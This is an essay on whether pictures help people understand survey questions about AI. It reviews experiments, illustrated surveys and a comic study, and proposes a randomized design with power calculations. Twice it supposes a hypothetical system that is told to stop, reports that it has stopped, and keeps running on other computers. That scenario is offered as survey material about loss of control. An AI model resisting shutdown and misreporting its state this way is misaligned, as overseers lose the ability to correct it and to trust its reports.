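In March 2020, researchers at the University of Delaware randomly varied which pictures of AI people saw before giving their opinion of it. Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues (2021), in *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, report that the pictures had no clear effect by themselves but did affect opinion when combined with a text. This seems to be the closest anyone has come to testing illustrations in a survey about AI. More recent surveys have used pictures freely, since AI can now generate one for any scenario, but have shown pictures to every respondent.

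### Virtual assistants, robots and the Terminator

The sample was 1,936 American adults from a nationally representative panel. All of them read a definition of AI as the ability of machines to think and make decisions much as humans do. One randomly assigned group also read that some say AI can improve lives and solve many of the world's problems (the "social progress" text). A second read that some say it brings many dangers and "could spell the end of humanity" (the "Pandora's box" text). A third read both texts, and a fourth read neither.

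The team separately assigned people to one of four image conditions. 453 people saw an Amazon Echo Dot speaker and the logo of Apple's Siri, while 474 saw two real personal robots, chosen to look somewhat human without being eerie. Another 548 saw menacing AIs from films, including a Terminator robot and Ultron from the *Avengers* series, and 461 saw no image. The four texts and four image conditions produced 16 combinations of about 120 people each.

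Everyone then said how strongly they supported or opposed developing AI, funding AI research with public money, and banning AI altogether. Bingaman and colleagues reversed the scores on the ban question and averaged the three answers into a score from 0 to 4, where 4 means the most support for AI.

| Text | People | Average support |
|---|---|---|
| None | 469 | 2.50 |
| Social progress | 504 | 2.59 |
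| Pandora's box | 490 | 2.41 |
| Both | 473 | 2.55 |

The 0.18-point gap between the two one-sided texts is statistically significant, but neither text differed significantly from no text. The paper gives 2.65 as the average for the whole sample, which is higher than the average of every group in the table, so it is probably a mistake or comes from a different weighting. The analysis of variance implies an average of about 2.51.

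The images had no significant effect of their own (*p* = 0.25). The combination of text and image did (*p* = 0.01). The usual measure of size here is partial eta squared, which divides the variation due to an effect by that variation plus the variation left unexplained. For the combination it is

18.85 / (18.85 + 1566.51) = 0.012

The same calculation gives 0.006 for the text and 0.002 for the image. All three values are small, and people's opinions varied widely for reasons unrelated to what the researchers showed them.

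Support was highest, at 2.70, among people who saw the Echo and Siri with the social progress text, and lowest, at 2.22, among people who saw the film AIs with the Pandora's box text. This gap of about half a point overstates the effect of the pictures, because part of it comes from the texts and because the highest and lowest of 16 groups this size would typically be about 0.3 points apart by chance.

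A better comparison holds the text constant. Among people who read the Pandora's box text, those who saw the film AIs scored about 0.26 points lower than the rest, with a margin of error of about 0.18. Among people who read the social progress text, those who saw the Echo and Siri scored about 0.14 points higher than the rest, which is within the margin of error. The evidence that a matching picture strengthens a text therefore comes mostly from pairing the Pandora's box text with the film AIs. Bingaman and colleagues had asked whether texts and images would interact, but had not predicted which pairs would differ from the others.

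They suggest that people may not have known what to conclude from the images until they read a text that stated the conclusion. This is more plausible for a picture of a smart speaker than for one of a Terminator. Perhaps people dismissed the Terminator as fiction unless they had just read that some people take the possibility of humanity's end seriously. Many may also have ignored the pictures, as respondents did in eye-tracking studies of other surveys.

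### Why the experiment tests persuasion

Bingaman's team chose the pictures because they were reassuring or menacing, predicted which would raise and which would lower support, and measured support. The experiment did not test comprehension, which would have required an intended meaning and a way to find out whether respondents arrived at it. The team did not ask respondents what they took "artificial intelligence" to mean. There was also no correct answer, since someone who saw the speaker and thought of speakers had not misread a question about AI in general.

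The experiment found no overall image effect, but it could easily have missed a large change in what people had in mind when they saw different pictures. In Zhang and Dafoe's survey, support for high-level machine intelligence was only 0.24 points lower than support for AI on a five-point scale. If the film images had made half the people who saw them think of something like high-level machine intelligence, average support might have fallen by about 0.12 points, barely more than the margin of error of about 0.11 for a comparison between two image groups.

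The film AIs may instead have made the warning more frightening without changing what people thought the question was about. A researcher who uses pictures to clarify a question would want them to improve understanding without adding fear, but the two effects look the same in average support.

### Illustrated surveys with no plain version

*What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues, 2026) used pictures to help people imagine unfamiliar tasks. In the survey, which ran from April to July 2026, 289 American adults who had used AI said how much of each task they would hand over to an AI agent. The 45 scenarios covered nine areas of life, such as travel, personal finance and mental health. Each person judged one randomly chosen scenario from each area, which gave 2,601 judgements, or about 58 per scenario.

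Each scenario had a short description and a realistic AI-generated picture. The team used the same instructions for all 45 pictures, changing only the activity, and asked for no people. It also left out the agent to avoid giving the system a particular body or interface. For each scenario, the team kept the first picture without obvious defects or a clear mismatch with the task. It told respondents that the pictures were AI-generated and did not show real events.

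These precautions make the scenarios more alike, but no group saw the descriptions alone, so the survey can't measure the pictures' effect. People wanted to delegate more in communication and travel than in mental health. A picture of emotional support that leaves out the person in distress may have made that task look colder, or made no difference. Each scenario also had only one picture, so the effect of the task can't be separated from the effect of its picture.

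The survey has open answers that bear on comprehension. Respondents willing to delegate at least a little of a task described how they would like the AI to do it. In 66% of the usable answers, people asked for help, suggestions or joint work, and in 48% they asked the AI to do the task or produce the result itself (an answer could count as both). The survey had defined an agent as a program that makes decisions and takes actions. Some respondents may have pictured a chatbot that gives advice, and others may have understood the definition but wanted the AI to do less than an agent could. Because the question was about what respondents wanted, the answers can't distinguish these two groups.

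*From Prompts to Preferences* (Brauner, 2026) presents a free platform for conjoint surveys that can show the same invented option as a table, a generated paragraph or a generated picture, which makes the missing comparison between formats much easier. The researcher defines the features and writes a basic instruction for the text or image model, and the software adds each option's features to that instruction. In a trial, 55 people in Britain each chose between two care robots eight times. The robots varied in size, way of moving, style and the room they were in, and all participants saw pictures without any text.

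Brauner measured how much each feature mattered by dividing the gap between its most and least popular versions by the sum of these gaps for all four features. Size came to 41%, way of moving to 28.5%, and room and style to about 15% each. Size may matter most to people, or it may be the easiest feature to see in a drawing. The styles included "functional" and "industrial", and respondents who could not tell these apart would appear not to care about style. The analysis treats the room as a feature of the robot, but in a picture it looks like scenery, and people may have preferred the robots in bedrooms because the bedrooms were nicer drawings.

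Randomly assigning people to see the same robots either in a table or as pictures would show how far these results depend on the format. Asking people to name the features they saw would show what they misread. Respondents rated the clarity of the alternatives 4.75 out of 5, but people can misread a picture and still find it clear. Brauner presents the trial as a demonstration, not as evidence about care robots. Everyone saw the same picture of a given robot, and Brauner suggests that future studies generate several pictures of each robot and assign them at random.

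The instructions for the robot drawings also asked for warm, friendly colours and a relaxed patient. This is harmless when people choose between two robots drawn in the same style, but the drawings would promote care robots in a survey on whether such robots are a good idea at all.

A few other studies combine pictures with checks on understanding. *AI-Induced Social Erosion* (2026), an experiment on whether using AI at work makes people less inclined to ask colleagues for help, introduced an imaginary workplace over several illustrated pages, with a comprehension check after each page. Its scenarios used icons to mark the details that changed. *Supporting Informed Self-Disclosure* (2026), a study of how to present AI estimates of privacy risks, tested whether participants had read the instructions by asking them in advance whether they would see panels of images, text or both. Comprehension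 checks like those in the first study could measure whether pictures help people understand, but only if some participants get the same scenarios without pictures.

### A comic about AI in the courts

In *How do science comics convey scientific information?*, Yi (2025) tested whether a comic could teach people about the risks of AI. For a master's thesis at Leiden University, Yi drew *Black Box*, a dystopian story about AI in law and government, and recruited 50 readers through social media. The readers answered the same seven questions before and after reading the comic.

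The average score on the three questions meant to measure knowledge rose from 3.81 to 3.89 out of 5 (*p* = 0.264), with a margin of error on the increase of about 0.14. Scores rose for 23 readers, fell for 16 and stayed the same for 11. The comic may have taught people a little or nothing, so Yi's statement that it "successfully conveyed" ideas such as algorithmic bias is too strong.

A larger problem is that the questions, like those in Bingaman's experiment, could not distinguish comprehension from persuasion. People rated how far they agreed with statements such as the claim that AI algorithms may be biased and unfair. A reader who had learned how biased data leads to unfair decisions would agree more strongly, but so would one who had only become more suspicious of AI. A question with a right answer, such as why the system in the story treated two defendants differently, would tell these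 two readers apart.

Yi also concludes that the comic most helped readers with weaker English, which would support the idea that pictures are most useful to people who struggle with text. The evidence is a 0.16 increase in scores among 12 people, with a margin of error of about 0.5. These readers started with the lowest scores, and low scores tend to rise on a second measurement anyway. The sample was also poorly suited to testing the idea, since more than 80% had at least a master's degree.

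The study lacks two comparison groups. People who answered twice without reading anything would show how much answers change just from repeating the questions, and people who read the same story in prose would show whether the drawings mattered. Yi describes an earlier experiment with a prose group, in which Lin and colleagues randomly gave 194 adults either a comic or a text with the same information about nanotechnology. Both increased knowledge, but the comic did more to increase people's interest in learning about science. If the same holds for AI, comics might do more to keep people in a survey than to help them understand AI.

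### What an AI system looks like

The robots in Brauner's trial have bodies that an illustrator can draw, but most AI systems have no natural appearance. The program that runs a chatbot may be spread across thousands of chips in several buildings, and a drawing of those buildings would not show what the program can do. An illustrator has to choose something else to represent the program, and respondents may base their answers on that image.

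Suppose a survey asks whether humans would be able to keep control of an advanced AI system. The table lists four ways to illustrate this scenario and what each might suggest. Nobody has tested these guesses.

| Drawing | What it might suggest | How people might misread the question |
|---|---|---|
| A human-like robot | A being with its own aims, but only one body to lock up | As a question about physical attack |
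| A chat window on a screen | A tool that waits for instructions | As a question about today's chatbots |
| Rows of servers | Equipment that a company owns and can unplug | As a question about who owns AI |
| An empty control room | People have already left or lost | As a question that has already been answered |

Some evidence suggests that a machine's appearance changes how people judge it. Neuroscience News' *The Appearance of Robots Affects Our Perception* describes a University of Helsinki experiment in which people read short stories about a moral dilemma and saw pictures of the decision-maker, which was a human, a traditional-looking robot, a somewhat human-like robot called iRobot or a very human-like one called iClooney. People considered a decision less ethical when a human-like robot made it than when a human or the traditional-looking robot did. The names also differed, so the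 pictures may not account for the whole effect. Still, giving an AI system a face in an illustration seems to affect how people judge it.

Leaving the system out of the illustration, as Wheeler's team did, works well when the question is about a task, because a picture of a thermostat or a suitcase shows what someone would be handing over. For a question about control, people need to judge the system's behaviour, which such a picture omits. A comic could show that behaviour through its effects. In the first panel, engineers order a system to stop, in the second their screens report that it has stopped, and in the third they discover it running somewhere else. The system never appears, but the engineers' faces will still look either calm or alarmed.

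"Superintelligence" is even harder to illustrate, because the Bryson Gillette definition covers nearly everything people do, while a panel can show only one activity. In a picture, a machine that wins a negotiation may look like a clever salesman, and one that designs a drug may look like a useful laboratory tool. Neither picture shows that the same system could do both and thousands of other things, which is much easier to convey in words.

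Pictures also don't remove the effects of labels. *Unremarkable to Remarkable AI Agent* (2025) used storyboards (short sequences of drawings) to ask older adults when they would want an AI agent to step in and help. Before the study, the team ran pilot interviews to check that people were responding to the need in the story and not to something else in it, and found two problems. People with memory impairment tended to react badly to technology described as "AI" or "agents", but were more open to the same scenarios when it was a "bot". Healthy older adults did not relate to characters with memory problems, so the team made all of the characters healthy.

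### Nothing yet on superintelligence or loss of control

Searches of preprints and the open web found no experiment that gave one group a written scenario about superintelligence or loss of human control and another group the same scenario in pictures. The searches did not cover every journal, so such an experiment may exist. For now, there is no known direct evidence on whether illustrations make questions about either subject easier to understand.

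The nearest studies vary something other than illustrations. Hou and colleagues changed the language of their articles, and Field gave experts different passages to read, but neither tested the effect of pictures. *Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025) measured citizens' sense of control over their government's use of AI after they had read short written scenarios about AI in welfare, tax and bail decisions.

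The Existential Risk Observatory, which campaigns for more attention to threats to human survival, came closer to comparing formats. In April 2023 it showed each of seven groups of 50 Americans an article or video about the dangers of AI and asked for their views before and after. Two of the items, an article and a video, came from Fox News. The article raised average concern by 0.9 points on a scale from 0 to 10, and the video raised it by 0.7. But the average estimate of the chance of extinction rose more after the video (about 8 percentage points) than after the article (about 4). Neither difference can confidently be attributed to format, because the article was about a pioneer of AI who thought it might wipe out humanity, while the video was about the White House's response to AI. With 50 people per group, differences this small could also be due to chance.

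### A test that would settle the matter

A survey could measure how illustrations affect answers to a question about loss of control by randomly assigning people to one of four versions. The question needs a narrower subject than the phrase "loss of control", so in this example the phrase means that people can no longer correct an AI system or switch it off.

| Group | What people see before saying how worried they are |
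|---|---|
| Bare term | "Losing control of advanced AI", with no explanation |
| Definition | The same, plus a sentence giving the intended meaning |
| Written scenario | The definition, plus a short story in which engineers order a system to stop and it keeps running on other computers |
| Illustrated scenario | The same definition and story, with a drawing for each sentence |

The last two groups read identical words, so any difference between them beyond chance must come from the drawings. This design doesn't test whether drawings can replace text for people who read with difficulty. Testing that would require a fifth group that sees drawings with very few words, and a sample that includes enough of these people.

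After answering, everyone would explain in their own words what they thought "losing control" meant. Coders who don't know which version a person saw would mark each explanation as right or wrong, using rules written in advance. The Existential Risk Observatory's *24% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* reports a question that needed similar coding. It asked people to list three possible causes of human extinction, and answers with "robots" or "computers" counted as mentioning AI, while "technology" did not. By this rule the share mentioning AI rose from 7% in December 2022 to 24% in the latest survey, but a stricter or looser rule would give different figures. The author calls the measure rough and notes that some participants didn't take the questions seriously.

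Respondents' explanations are weak evidence of understanding in this design, because people can repeat a story they have just read without understanding it. Respondents should therefore also judge a few new cases. A factory system that blocks every attempt to correct it fits the intended meaning of loss of control. A hacker stealing an obedient AI system does not, nor does a company choosing not to switch off a profitable one. People who have understood the idea should be able to sort such cases even if the drawings showed a different setting, such as a power station.

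Rethink Priorities wanted to include an open question on extinction in a large survey but decided it would take too much time and money. Two coders who each spent a minute on every answer would need 75 hours in total to code about 2,250 answers. A language model could do most of the coding if people checked a random sample from every group.

Researchers should also record how many people in each group stop early or answer "don't know". If the drawings keep weak readers who would otherwise have left, the illustrated group could misread the question more often than the written group, even if the drawings helped everyone. Researchers can guard against this by also comparing how many of the people assigned to each version, as a share, finished and understood the question.

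The number of people needed depends on the smallest improvement worth finding. Suppose that 40% of people misread the written scenario and drawings reduce this to 32%. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)) / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% power, which is the chance of detecting a real difference of the chosen size. With *p*₁ at 0.40 and *p*₂ at 0.32, the formula gives 7.85 × 0.4576 / 0.0064, or about 560 people per group and 2,240 for all four. Groups of this size would also give about an 80% chance of detecting a fall in "don't know" answers from 18% to 12%, where 18% is the share in YouGov's question about AI ending the human race.

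The 40% figure is an assumption, since nobody has measured how many people misread such a scenario. If only 20% misread it and drawings reduced this to 16%, also a fall of one fifth, each group would need about 1,440 people. A small pilot with the bare term and the written scenario would give a better starting figure before anyone paid for drawings.

The figure of 560 also assumes that all drawings of the scenario work equally well. The survey should use several sets of drawings, preferably by different illustrators and with different stand-ins for the AI system, and show each person in the illustrated group one set at random, so that the result doesn't depend on the quirks of a single set. If the misreading rate varies between sets with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, keeping 80% power for a conclusion about illustrated versions of this scenario in general would require the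 following numbers.

| Sets of drawings | People needed per group |
|---|---|
| 3 | No number is enough |
| 6 | About 1,150 |
| 10 | About 810 |
| 20 | About 660 |

With ten sets of drawings instead of six, the survey would need about 340 fewer people in each of the four groups, so the extra drawings would probably cost less than the interviews they replace.
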